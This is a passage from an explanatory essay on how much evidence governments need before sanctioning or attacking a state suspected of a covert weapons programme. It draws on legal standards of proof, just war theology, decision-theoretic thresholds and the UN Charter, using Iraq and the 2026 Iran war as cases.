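# Evidentiary standards for coercive action against a state's covert weapons or technology programmes

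## The decision and the terms used to describe it

Governments sometimes believe that another state is secretly building a weapon, or a technology it could turn into one, and try to stop it. Their methods have ranged from refusing export licences to bombing reactors. Lawyers, intelligence analysts, weapons inspectors and ethicists have asked how much proof such action requires, mostly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and more recently about advanced AI. They do not share a vocabulary, and some of their disagreements arise because they use the same word with different meanings.

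Some states have hidden weapons programmes. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections he describes, covers three states that had gone far in pursuing nuclear weapons: South Africa, Iraq and Libya. South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices, dismantled them in secret by 1991 and declared them only in 1993. But suspicions of a hidden programme can also be wrong, as the United States and its allies learned after they invaded Iraq in 2003.

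The accusing government usually works from thin evidence. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005 by a panel the US president had appointed, explains why. States guard secrets about weapons of mass destruction as closely as any they have. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and often ran its human sources from a distance. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks, and the commission thought doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of them.

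Courts also do not normally rule before the government acts. According to Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, states decide for themselves, at least at first, whether they are entitled to use force in self-defence, and most often produce the supporting evidence afterwards. The United Nations Security Council can authorise measures in advance, but it is a political body, and any of its five permanent members can block a decision. The accusing state therefore often investigates and judges its own case.

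If a government waits for better evidence, the suspected state may finish the weapon or move the work somewhere harder to reach. Acting early is also risky, because the decision then depends more on intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* concluded that, in the Iraqi case, the world's three best intelligence services could not supply information accurate enough for action in the absence of an imminent threat.

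### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is one side's duty to establish a disputed fact. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that duty. International courts apply no consistent standard, but they are fairly consistent about the burden. They follow the maxim *actori incumbit probatio*, which Green explains as a rule that whoever relies on a fact must establish it.

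The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side that carries it then loses. The WMD Commission found that before the Iraq war, American analysts "shifted the burden of proof" by requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons of mass destruction. An accused state can hardly ever meet that demand, because however many buildings it opens, the accuser can always suppose that the weapons are in another.

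Lawyers also recognise a lighter duty, which can shift between the parties during a dispute. Once one side produces enough evidence to call for an answer, the other must rebut it or risk losing the point. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, calls this the evidential burden and distinguishes it from the duty to persuade. A government may fairly ask a suspected state to explain a strange purchase, but it does not follow that the state must prove its innocence.

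Choosing a standard of proof also means choosing who bears the consequences of mistakes. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court decided how much proof Texas needed before it could commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides. In an ordinary dispute over money, the parties share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The Court set the standard for commitment between these two, because wrongful confinement would harm the patient far more than a mistake the other way would harm the state. *Addington* is American domestic law and does not bind governments in their foreign relations, but its reasoning applies there by analogy.

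### The ladder of standards

Five standards come up again and again, and writers usually arrange them as a ladder.

The lowest standard is *credible information*. The *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* required the U.S. president to report every foreign person about whom there was credible information of a transfer of listed nuclear, chemical, biological or missile goods to Iran. The president could then refuse that person arms sales and export licences. The Act's definitions section does not define "credible information". In ordinary use the phrase means something like a report from a source that there is some reason to believe.

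The next standard is *reasonable grounds to believe*. *Weighing Evidence*, the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's guide for its own tribunals, describes it as more than mere suspicion and distinguishes it from the balance of probabilities, the usual civil test. Canadian police must meet the same standard when they apply for a search warrant. Kimberly Prost, who reviewed names on the UN's al-Qaida sanctions list, wanted a test that belonged to no single legal system and chose sufficient information to give a "reasonable and credible" basis. She told Canadian legislators, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that she would probably have used reasonable grounds to believe if she had been writing for Canada alone, and that the criminal standard does not suit sanctions.

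The next standard up is *more likely than not*, which lawyers also call the preponderance of the evidence or the balance of probabilities. The accuser's version must be more probable than its denial, by any margin. *Clear and convincing evidence*, in Green's definition, requires the claim to be substantially more likely than not. Burger noted that American courts have used it for allegations of fraud and for deportation and the removal of citizenship, where a person stands to lose more than money. The highest standard is proof *beyond reasonable doubt*, which older writers called moral certainty. It does not require mathematical proof.

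The standards of proof are less settled in practice than a ranked list suggests. Green finds four standards in the decisions of international tribunals, and Farnelli finds three. Both include *prima facie* proof, but Green defines it as evidence that points towards the claim, and Farnelli as evidence that will suffice if the other side fails to answer. Neither the Statute nor the Rules of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, mentions a standard of proof, and Bills, in a thesis at Lund University, finds that the court adapts its standard to the context. In civil-law countries such as France, Italy and Germany, judges ask whether the evidence has convinced them, and they must give rational grounds for being convinced. When a government announces "clear and convincing evidence" to the world, part of its audience has no exact equivalent for the phrase.

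Some official formulas have no agreed rank among the standards of proof. American, British and Australian legal officers have said that a state needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) ranks this standard below "more likely than not". But Daniel Bethlehem, the lawyer who framed the formula, wrote in a footnote that the conclusion must be capable of reliable support "with a high degree of confidence", which sounds much stricter.

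Writers often attach percentages to the standards of proof: just over 50 percent for more likely than not, perhaps 75 for clear and convincing evidence, and 90 or 95 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. These figures are useful for working through an argument, provided they are treated as illustrations rather than legal thresholds or measurements. Farnelli reports that lawyers generally agree that probability here is a legal idea rather than a mathematical one, referring to how strongly someone believes a fact or how well they can justify the belief. In 1979 Burger conceded that there were no directly relevant empirical studies of how jurors understood the standards. He guessed that people grasp the difference between the civil and criminal standards better than they grasp the intermediate one.

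### The forms of coercion

The mildest measures are those a state is already free to take. Lawyers call them retorsion, meaning unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, gave as examples limits on diplomatic contact, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and various embargoes. Export controls are often retorsion too, since a state may refuse to sell machine tools or computer chips unless it has promised to supply them.

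A state taking a countermeasure breaks an obligation it owes to another state, for instance by freezing assets that an agreement protects, and justifies the breach as a response to a wrong that the other state committed first. Under the International Law Commission's draft rules, countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate and temporary, and must be reversible as far as possible. The other state must also have actually committed the wrong. A state that misjudges this "acts at its peril", the commission wrote, and may itself have to answer for a breach.

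The word "sanctions" covers both kinds of measure and those the Security Council orders. The United Nations Charter lets the Council interrupt economic relations, transport and communications, partly or completely. If the Council judges such steps inadequate, it may turn to blockade and operations by air, sea or land forces.

Sabotage and cyberattack are hard to place in this order because they can range from copying a few files to wrecking a plant as thoroughly as a bomb would. States seldom admit to either, so outsiders may never examine the evidence behind them. Open military force comes last and ranges from a single air strike to an invasion.

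More severe measures are usually harder to reverse, though not always. An official can reissue an export licence within days and a bank can release a frozen account, but nobody can bring back people killed in a strike. A broad embargo is easy to lift on paper, but after several years it may have damaged health and livelihoods in ways that lifting it will not repair. The commission's requirement does not fully account for such damage, because it mainly concerns whether the two states can resume their legal relations. Someone deciding how much evidence a measure needs would also want to know what harm would remain if the accusation proved false and the measure was withdrawn.

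### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is the conclusion that a programme exists when it does not. The standard example is the US intelligence estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Post-war investigators found that Iraq had made no attempt to do so since 1991. A miss is the failure to recognise a programme that does exist. This also happened with Iraq, where US analysts had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme as of November 1990 but learned after the Gulf War that a large one had been under way.

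International inspectors had missed much of the same work. Iraq carried out secret activities in undeclared buildings at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has argued that the wider powers it later gained would have prevented most of these activities.

For a given body of evidence, a government that requires stronger proof before it acts will coerce fewer innocent states but let more real programmes continue, and relaxing the standard has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is a large part of the case for inspections and more careful intelligence work. People living in the accused state bear most of the harm from a false alarm, while a miss endangers whoever the finished weapon threatens.

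One error can also lead to the other. The WMD Commission found that analysts who remembered how well Iraq had hidden its work before 1991 later took contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something.

### What an accuser may need to prove

The statement "They have a secret weapons programme" can contain up to four separate claims, and evidence that settles one may leave the others open.

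The accuser has to show that the activity exists. This is the most concrete of the four claims, and photographs, purchase records or samples can sometimes settle it. But people may agree on all the physical facts and still disagree about how to interpret them. Nobody doubted that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most US agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, partly because they could be used that way. The tubes also had exactly the dimensions and material of those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and post-war investigators concluded that rockets best explained the purchase. Goods with both permitted and prohibited uses are called dual-use, and they complicate nearly every case of this kind.

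If a state is accused of breaking a rule, the activity must also be prohibited. Whether it is depends on what the state has agreed to or what the Security Council has imposed on it. South Africa built its nuclear devices before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, so an accurate report of its work in the 1980s would not have shown a breach of that treaty. Some rules are easier to apply than others. For example, the United Nations had limited the range of Iraq's missiles, which engineers can measure. The WMD Commission remarked that the excess range was just about the only thing the agencies got right.

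Intent to do harm is a separate question, because a state might want a weapon to attack, to deter an attack, or to have the option later, and the equipment may look the same in all three cases. The Carnegie Endowment observed that intelligence services can assess capabilities more easily than intent, and urged as much rigour as possible in judging intent. A similar difficulty was central to *Addington*. Burger argued that the criminal standard works because it applies to "specific, knowable facts", whereas a finding that someone is ill and likely to be dangerous depends on expert interpretation.

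Finally, the accuser may need to show that time is short. In 1997 US analysts judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but they could not say whether that period had already begun. In law, this is the question of imminence. The United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about how far ahead of an attack they may invoke that right.

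Different measures depend on different combinations of the four claims. A government can refuse an export licence on evidence about a single buyer. A countermeasure requires an actual wrong, so it depends on the first two claims. An argument for striking before an attack depends heavily on the last two, which are usually the hardest to support.

When a case depends on all four claims, it can be less certain than any one of them. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure of each claim and the claims are independent. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Real claims are rarely independent, since a state that hides a forbidden activity is probably more likely than others to mean harm by it. The true figure may therefore well be higher, though it cannot exceed the probability of the least certain claim.

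### The order of the work

A government handling a suspicion carefully first decides how certain it needs to be to take the measure it has in mind. If it waits until the reports are in, it can too easily choose a standard that they already meet. It then establishes the legal requirements, which differ between military force and sanctions or export controls. Next it weighs its intelligence and, where the suspected state or an existing agreement allows, sends inspectors to test it. It must compare their findings with the accusation, because a capability may fall well short of a weapons programme. It must then decide how much of the case to show to others and whose judgement of it to accept.

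Suspected covert AI development calls for the same steps, but two of them have much less earlier work to draw on. Governments have not settled what would count as a violation or how much an outsider could detect.

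## How certain a state must be

Catholic theologians and early international lawyers mostly wanted a ruler to have moral certainty, or something close to it, before starting a war. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, estimate the harm that each kind of mistake would do and use it to calculate how probable the accusation must be, so their standard varies from case to case. A decision theorist may accept a probability of one in four for a suspected programme where a theologian would require near-certainty.

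### Doubt in the just war tradition

The just war tradition is a body of mainly Christian thought about when war is permissible. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave three conditions for a just war, which Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* lists as sovereign authority, just cause and right intention. In the sixteenth century, Spanish theologians considered how sure a ruler had to be that a war met these conditions.

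Francisco de Vitoria argued in *On the Indians, or on the Law of War*, a 1539 lecture at Salamanca, that a prince's belief in his own cause is not always enough to make a war just. He observed that princes nearly always think they are in the right. If sincere belief were enough, very many wars would be just on both sides, and both armies would be made up of innocent people whom nobody could lawfully kill. The prince's opinion had to meet "the standard of a wise man's judgment". He had to examine the case with great care, listen to those who opposed the war on grounds of fairness, and consult people who spoke freely and without anger or greed. Vitoria thought that war should rest on the judgement of many wise and upright people, not the king's alone, and that councillors who failed to look into the causes of an unjust war shared the blame for it.

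When there were plausible arguments on both sides, Vitoria favoured whoever already held the disputed property. If the King of France lawfully possessed Burgundy but his right to it was doubtful, the Emperor could not drive him out by force while the doubt lasted. A judge would never evict a holder on a doubtful claim, and princes had to follow the same rule because, with no judge above them, they judged their own cases. The holder also had to investigate his own title and hear the other side calmly. If he neglected this, he no longer held the property in good faith.

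Vitoria's kings agreed about who held Burgundy and disputed who had a right to it, whereas a state accused of running a covert weapons programme usually denies that the programme exists. The nearest equivalent to possession is probably the state's right to be left alone in its own territory. On that reading, doubt protects the accused state, although the state still ought to answer reasonable questions. The rule works less well when delay changes the situation, because a covert programme might produce a weapon during ten years of argument, while Burgundy would still be there.

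Vitoria also held that the only just cause for starting a war was a wrong already received, so evidence of a weapon would not be enough by itself. He reasoned that a prince has no more authority over foreigners than over his own subjects, and may not use the sword against subjects who have done nothing wrong. He did allow a prince to destroy an enemy's fortress to avert a dangerous attack, but only within a war that an earlier wrong had justified. A hidden programme might therefore count as a cause for war if it broke an obligation, but it would not count merely because it was dangerous.

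Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit of a later generation, accepted weaker proof. *The Law of War in Francisco Suárez* (Macedo, 2012) dates most of his treatise on war to 1584, though the treatise was published only in 1621. Suárez compared the king to a judge in a property dispute, who awards the property to the party with the more probable claim. A king who examined the matter and found his own claim more probable could demand the property and go to war if the other side refused. In modern terms, this standard is "more likely than not". Scholars still argue about how far Suárez obliged kings to accept arbitration.

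Other theologians of the time were more permissive about doubt in general. According to *Probabilism, just war and sovereign supremacy in the work of Gabriel Vázquez*, probabilists taught that a person may follow a probable opinion "even when the contrary opinion is more probable". "Probable" here meant that an opinion had respectable arguments or authorities behind it, so two opposite opinions could both be probable. Vázquez was the first Jesuit to defend the doctrine. Schwartz (2019) explains that if war enforces a judge's ruling, and a judge may rule on a probable opinion, then two kings can each rule in their own favour and each be entitled to fight. Vázquez criticised the rules that Suárez and the canon lawyer Navarrus had proposed for disputed cases, because he thought they left some cases uncovered.

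Robert Bellarmine took the opposite view from his fellow Jesuit Suárez. He wrote that war is an act of retributive justice and that it is unjust to punish anyone "for a cause not yet proved", as quoted by the philosopher Edward Feser in *Does Just War Doctrine Require Moral Certainty?* (First Things, 2026). On this view, a ruler who attacks while in doubt sins, like a judge who condemns a man whose offence is uncertain. The soldiers who obey the ruler do not sin, just as an executioner does not sin by carrying out the judge's sentence.

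Suárez and Bellarmine both compared the ruler to a judge, but they reached different standards because Suárez had a civil court in mind and Bellarmine a criminal one. Burger's reasoning in *Addington* would support the criminal standard for war, since a mistaken war kills people. But Bellarmine's argument depends on war being a punishment. A government that bombs an enrichment plant can reply that it wants to prevent an attack, not punish anyone. Bellarmine's rule would then not apply, but the government would have to explain what entitles it to kill people whom nobody has found guilty of anything.

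In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius wrote that fear of a neighbour's growing strength is no ground for war. A state must first be sure, "with a moral Certainty", that the neighbour has both sufficient forces and "a full Intention to injure us" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*). Even the best evidence of a secret weapon would not meet this test, because it would not establish the neighbour's intention.

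Grotius gave his reasons in the chapter *On Doubtful Causes*. He agreed with Aristotle that moral reasoning never reaches the certainty of mathematics, and compared the space between right and wrong to twilight, whose beginning and end are hard to fix. If the arguments were equal, a person could choose either side when little was at stake, but should choose the safer side when lives were at stake, on the maxim that it is better to acquit the guilty than to condemn the innocent. He considered peace the safer side and recommended conferences and arbitration to keep it.

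Grotius also held that a claimant who knows that his cause is just but "cannot produce sufficient proofs" against the holder may not resort to arms. This rule would bar a government from using force if it were sure of its case because of a spy it could not expose. But Grotius was discussing claims to things that someone else possesses, and the rule need not apply to a state that is already under attack.

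### Moral certainty and the Iran war

Feser used this tradition to argue against the war the United States began against Iran in 2026, partly over Iran's nuclear programme. Several Catholic writers had defended the war, or declined to condemn it, while admitting that its justice was debatable. Feser replies that anyone who admits this should oppose the war, because the tradition came to require moral certainty that a war is just. He cites Bellarmine, Alphonsus Liguori (an eighteenth-century moral theologian) and several twentieth-century manuals. He also quotes the scholar John Eppstein, who judged that the school soon rejected Suárez's "dangerous opinion of probable justice".

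Feser illustrates the certainty required with a hunter who is thinking of firing into some bushes. The hunter may fire only if he is certain nobody is behind them. If he thinks this merely probable and fires anyway, he has acted recklessly even if he hits no one. Feser's other example is a jury deciding whether to have an accused murderer executed. Catholic World Report's *Just War Doctrine and the Duties of Soldiers* (2026) also uses the hunter, and adds that soldiers, unlike governments, do not ordinarily have to make this determination themselves.

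The example of the hunter is persuasive partly because he has little to lose by not shooting. Suppose instead that a bear in the bushes is about to kill his companion, and that he is 90 percent sure no other person is there. Many people would think he may shoot, although he is no more certain than before that the bushes are clear of people. Someone who believes that a covert programme threatens a city will say that this is the better comparison. Feser could answer that the hunter knows the bear is there, while a government seldom knows that the threat is real, and with a suspected programme that is usually the point in dispute.

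Some readers objected that the authorities Feser cites require certainty only about just cause. They argued that stopping an oppressive government from getting nuclear weapons is surely a just cause, so the war meets the standard even if its prospects are uncertain. Feser replied in *Misunderstanding the "just cause" condition of just war doctrine* (2026) that almost any war would meet the standard if its aim were described abstractly enough, as Germany could have done in the Second World War by saying it only wanted "living space". He also argued that the manuals treat last resort, proportion and hope of success as parts of just cause, so certainty about the cause must include them.

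Feser's textual evidence is mixed. Heinrich Rommen, whom he cites, did write in 1945 that injury to innocents is a just cause "always supposing" that the intervention can achieve its purpose without doing greater damage. One reader replied that Rommen goes on to allow war on a merely probable cause if the opponent refuses fair arbitration, but Feser disputes that reading. Another reader found a line in the manual by John McHugh and Charles Callan which states that a ruler with only probable evidence of a past injury "may have certainty that it will be done" unless war prevents it. A government that attacks a suspected programme claims this certainty about a future injury, so this manual, at least, leaves room for preventive war if the evidence is good enough.

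Moral certainty may be easier to reach under the same manual's definition than Feser's jury example implies. According to the definition, as quoted by a reader, a judgement is morally certain when the opposite is so unlikely that it would be imprudent to be moved by it. The manual's first example is a person who believes what a reputedly truthful and competent witness has told him. By that test, a government could reach moral certainty on the word of one trusted informant.

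The theologian Steven A. Long made a more moderate case in *Moral Certitude and the Iran War*, also in First Things. He agrees that a government should be certain its cause is just, but does not think it can be equally certain that war will leave things better than before. One can be sure, he argues, that helping Poland before the Second World War was a good aim and still wonder whether Britain's guarantee was wise. Feser had already conceded part of this, since he asks a government to be certain only that it has serious prospects of success. They still disagree about how an outsider should treat an honest doubt about those prospects. Feser thinks such a doubt settles the matter against the war, while Long thinks that reasonable people may differ and that private citizens usually lack the facts on which a president relies.

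In *Just War Theory and Epic Fury*, R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things, would give political leaders the benefit of the doubt because they have so many complex factors to weigh. Vitoria offers some support for this, since he let ordinary subjects rely on their betters. But he allowed it only because he expected the prince's council to have examined the case first, and he did not trust the king to do it alone. The Iraqi case is another reason for caution about deferring to leaders, since those who had seen the secret intelligence were as wrong as the public.

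Catholic World Report's *A Cautious Case for the Iran War* (2026) calls the status of Iran's nuclear programme "admittedly uncertain" and bases the required certainty on fifty years of Iranian attacks on Americans. Long's defence of the war relies on a similar record. If that argument succeeds, it justifies a response to the attacks, but it does not strengthen the nuclear accusation. A government that wants to destroy a suspected weapons plant still needs evidence that the plant is there.

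Requiring certainty about every condition of a just war is also stricter than it sounds, because doubts accumulate across the conditions as they do across the separate claims in an accusation. To be 95 percent sure that a war meets five independent conditions, a government would have to be about 99 percent sure of each one. Nigel Biggar, an Anglican theologian, doubts that people can often be that sure. He told AmirAli Maleki in *Can War Ever Be Just?* that certainty is "in very short supply in human affairs" and that unchecked injustice tends to grow. He also distinguishes whether a war was justified in fact from whether those who chose it deserve blame for what they could not have known, two questions that critics often confuse.

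Some Catholics would now abandon just war theory. *7 reasons to consider moving on from Just War Theory* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has called it outdated, and The Irish Times' *Pope Leo is right* (2026) reports his complaint that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. Strictly requiring certainty is one way to address that complaint while keeping the theory.

### Calculating the threshold

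Decision theorists start with the consequences of acting and of not acting. Let *p* be the probability that the programme exists. If it does, action brings a net benefit *B*, which is the harm it prevents minus the harm it does. If there is no programme, action does harm *C* and prevents nothing. The expected gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), the threshold probability above which action does more good than harm on average.

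Suppose acting against a real programme would do three times as much good as acting against one that doesn't exist would do harm, so that *C* is 1 and *B* is 3. The threshold is then 1/(3 + 1), or 25 percent. Running the calculation backwards shows what someone who insists on a given standard must believe about the stakes.

| Probability required | Harm of acting wrongly (*C*) compared with benefit of acting rightly (*B*) |
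|---|---|
| 1 percent | one ninety-ninth as large |
| 25 percent | one third as large |
| 50 percent | equal |
| 75 percent | 3 times as large |
| 95 percent | 19 times as large |

Requiring 95 percent certainty before an air strike implies that a wrongful strike is nineteen times as bad as a successful one is good. That may be reasonable if the suspected weapon is minor and the strike could start a regional war, but it is harder to defend if the weapon could destroy a city. A believer in moral certainty can follow Feser and Bellarmine in rejecting the comparison, since they do not think a ruler may add up harms in this way.

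*B* is easy to overestimate, because a state with a programme may never finish the weapon or use it. If a weapon would kill a million people but has only a one-in-twenty chance of ever being used, destroying it saves 50,000 lives on average. States can also easily underestimate *C*, which includes retaliation, damage to the accuser's credibility next time and the possibility that a state without a programme will start one after the attack.

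### Strikes that fail and evidence that may improve

The simple formula assumes that the action works. Suppose a strike does one unit of harm wherever it lands, and that destroying a real programme prevents four units. *B* is 3, *C* is 1 and the threshold is 25 percent, as before. If the strike has only an even chance of destroying the programme, it prevents two units on average, *B* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If the chance is one in four, *B* is zero, and the strike is not worth making even if the government is certain that the programme exists.

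A failed strike may also make things worse, for instance by leading the other state to move its equipment underground and hurry to finish the weapon. If failure adds one unit of harm, the threshold in the even-chance case rises from 50 to about 67 percent. Proof that a programme exists therefore does not show that an attack would help.

Whether the government can wait matters just as much. Suppose the stakes are the original ones, with *B* at 3 and *C* at 1, and the government puts the probability of a programme at 40 percent. That is well above the threshold, and acting now has an expected gain of 0.6. But suppose also that an inspection would settle the question, with an 80 percent chance that the government could still act effectively afterwards. The expected gain from waiting is then 0.4 × 0.8 × 3, or 0.96. Waiting is better because it spares an innocent state and usually leaves time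 to stop a guilty one.

If *d* is the chance that the government can still act after the truth comes out, it should act at once only when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + (1 − *d*)*B*). In this example, the threshold for acting immediately is 62.5 percent instead of 25. With only a 10 percent chance of acting later, the threshold would fall to about 27 percent. Imminence matters partly because a government that has time to learn more gives up little by waiting.

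The inspection does not have to be perfect to be worth having. If it would miss one real programme in five and wrongly accuse one innocent state in twenty, the gain from waiting in the same example falls to about 0.74, which is still more than 0.6.

Milder measures have a similar effect. If sanctions would do half as much good as the strike against a real programme and a fifth as much harm to an innocent state, they are worth imposing once the probability that the programme is real passes about 12 percent. The government should then compare the strike with sanctions instead of with doing nothing, and the strike becomes the better choice only above about 35 percent. The just war condition of last resort partly serves the same purpose, though theologians do not derive it from calculations of this kind.

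### The one percent doctrine

The best-known example of a very low threshold comes from the United States. In November 2001, officials briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Cheney concluded the government had to treat a one percent chance of this as "a certainty in terms of our response".

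By the formula, a one percent threshold makes sense only if *B* is at least 99 times *C*. A threshold that low may be defensible for some measures. The weapon that would kill a million people and has one chance in twenty of being used would kill 50,000 people on average. If a strike would certainly destroy it and would kill 1,000 people, the threshold is 2 percent. It could be lower still for questioning a scientist or freezing a bank account. But an invasion that would kill 100,000 people would kill more than the 50,000 it would save on average, so no amount of proof would justify it on these figures.

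Cheney's rule fixes the probability at which a government must respond and ignores the consequences of responding. It also treats a 1 percent suspicion the same as a 60 percent one, although a government with limited forces and inspectors would want to deal with the likelier case first. Suspicions at the 1 percent level are common. If a government acted on 100 of them and its estimates were accurate, it would be wrong in about 99 cases.

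### Whether a demand for certainty rewards concealment

Critics of the certainty standard can point out that the accused state controls much of the evidence. If other governments act only when they are certain, a state can avoid coercive action by hiding its work well enough. Iraq, for example, hid a great deal of its nuclear work before 1991.

*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, presents a mathematical model of a state that may be arming in secret and a rival that may attack to prevent it. If the rival can see the decision to arm, the threat of attack deters the state and there is peace. If the rival might not see it, the state is tempted to arm and present the weapon as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

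They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. A simplified version of the model shows why. When the evidence is inconclusive, the suspect will arm more often if its rival never attacks and less often if its rival always does. Their behaviour settles at the point where the rival is indifferent between attacking and holding back, which is where the probability of a programme equals the rival's threshold for attacking. If that threshold is 25 percent, three out of four attacks on such evidence hit a state with no programme. If war becomes less burdensome for the rival and the threshold falls to 10 percent, nine out of ten do. So *p* depends partly on the policy the government is known to follow, and is not a fixed fact that the government only has to measure.

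A low evidentiary threshold can fail to deter states from starting programmes, because a state has grounds to stay unarmed only if doing so makes an attack less likely. Suppose that under a lax standard 70 percent of states with programmes are attacked, and 60 percent of states without them. Giving up a programme then lowers a state's risk by only 10 percentage points. Under a stricter standard the figures might be 50 and 5 percent, and giving up a programme would lower the risk by 45 points. The stricter standard lets more existing programmes continue, but it gives states a better reason not to start one.

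A state may refuse inspections even when it has no weapons to hide. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled a small power that can refuse inspections to keep a large power unsure whether it is armed. They found that this ambiguity can substitute for weapons, because an enemy may hesitate to attack a state that might be armed. If so, a government that treats refusal as proof of weapons will sometimes attack a state that was bluffing, and one that forces every state to reveal its weakness may give some of them a reason to arm.

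None of this justifies a rule of never acting without certainty, since a rival that could count on such a rule would have a strong incentive to hide its programme. But the models support improving detection before lowering the evidence required for an attack, because better detection works against states that are arming, while a lower threshold mostly increases the danger to states that are not.

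### Killing on a guess, and invented numbers

With a threshold of 25 percent, a government may launch a strike it thinks will probably kill people for nothing. The calculation weighs these deaths against the lives the government expects to save. Many philosophers think this is the wrong way to reason about killing.

Jeff McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) that a person is liable to attack in war only if he is responsible for a wrongful threat. When a preventive war begins, most of the target state's soldiers have not yet threatened anyone, and they may know nothing of their leaders' plans. McMahan does not conclude that preventive war is always wrong, but he shows that proof of a weapons programme does not establish that the conscripts guarding it are liable to attack. The same is surely true of the people who live nearby.

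In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), Seth Lazar argues that, other things equal, a killing is worse the more likely it is that the victim is innocent. This is a graded version of the intuition behind Feser's hunter. It also means that *C* should change as the evidence weakens, because a strike on weak evidence would be a more serious wrong than one on strong evidence, even if both were mistaken.

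Giving extra weight to the harm a government itself causes brings part of this into the arithmetic. In the earlier example, a strike did one unit of harm and could prevent four. If killing someone is three times as bad as failing to save someone, the strike's harm counts as three units. *B* then falls to 1, *C* rises to 3 and the threshold goes from 25 to 75 percent, roughly where writers put clear and convincing evidence. If killing is four times as bad, the threshold reaches 100 percent. A moderate belief that killing is worse than letting die is therefore enough to make a permissive formula demanding.

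It also shows how much depends on a number that nobody can measure. The government that wants to strike will usually estimate *p*, *B* and *C* itself, and if it imagines a bad enough catastrophe, it can justify acting on almost any suspicion. The certainty standard is harder to manipulate in this way, although Vitoria noticed that princes can persuade themselves they are certain, and so can governments.

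David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that a government that permits itself a preventive attack relies on a rule that other states can also use. Two rivals who distrust each other may both calculate that an attack would do more good than harm, and each may then fear the other's calculation. Luban therefore thinks we should judge the consequences of the general rule, and he expects a broad permission for preventive war to produce too many wars. He would allow an exception when a state with a militaristic ideology and a record of violence is building the means to threaten others. This exception depends partly on the state's past conduct, which outsiders can usually establish better than its secret plans.

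The formula is more useful if a government works with ranges instead of single figures. Suppose its advisers agree that *C* is 1 but put *B* anywhere between 1 and 9. The threshold then lies between 10 and 50 percent. If the probability of a programme is 5 percent, they can all agree not to strike. If it is 30 percent, the answer depends on whose estimate of *B* one accepts, so the calculation alone cannot settle the matter. At 80 percent, the probability exceeds the threshold on every adviser's estimate, but the government still has to ask whether the strike would work, whether it could safely wait and whether it is permissible to kill the people who would die.

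## What the law requires before force

A government that decides, on moral grounds or by calculating the stakes, that it ought to destroy a suspected weapons plant also needs a legal basis for the attack. In modern law only two are likely to be available: Security Council authorisation and self-defence.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by an international committee of lawyers, rejects the argument that this wording permits an air raid on one factory because the raid takes no land and topples no government. The Charter's drafters added those words to reassure weaker states, and they wanted a ban without loopholes. They considered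 counting economic pressure as force but decided against it, so sanctions fall under other rules. Force used as punishment is also illegal, so a modern government could not legally defend a strike by adopting Bellarmine's view of war as retributive justice.

The Security Council can authorise force, even if no attack has occurred, once it determines that there is a threat to the peace and that milder measures would be inadequate. A hidden weapons programme therefore fits this exception fairly well if the Council's members agree that it is a threat. The Charter sets no standard of proof for their decision. The Council usually authorises force by permitting "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". The International Law Association insists that authorisation cannot be implied.

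The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new Security Council resolution authorising force. They argued that Iraq had broken the disarmament conditions the Council imposed after the Gulf War, and that this breach revived the Council's earlier permission to use force. A clear majority of legal scholars found this unpersuasive. On that argument, the allies would have needed to prove only that Iraq had broken its obligations, not that it was about to attack anyone.

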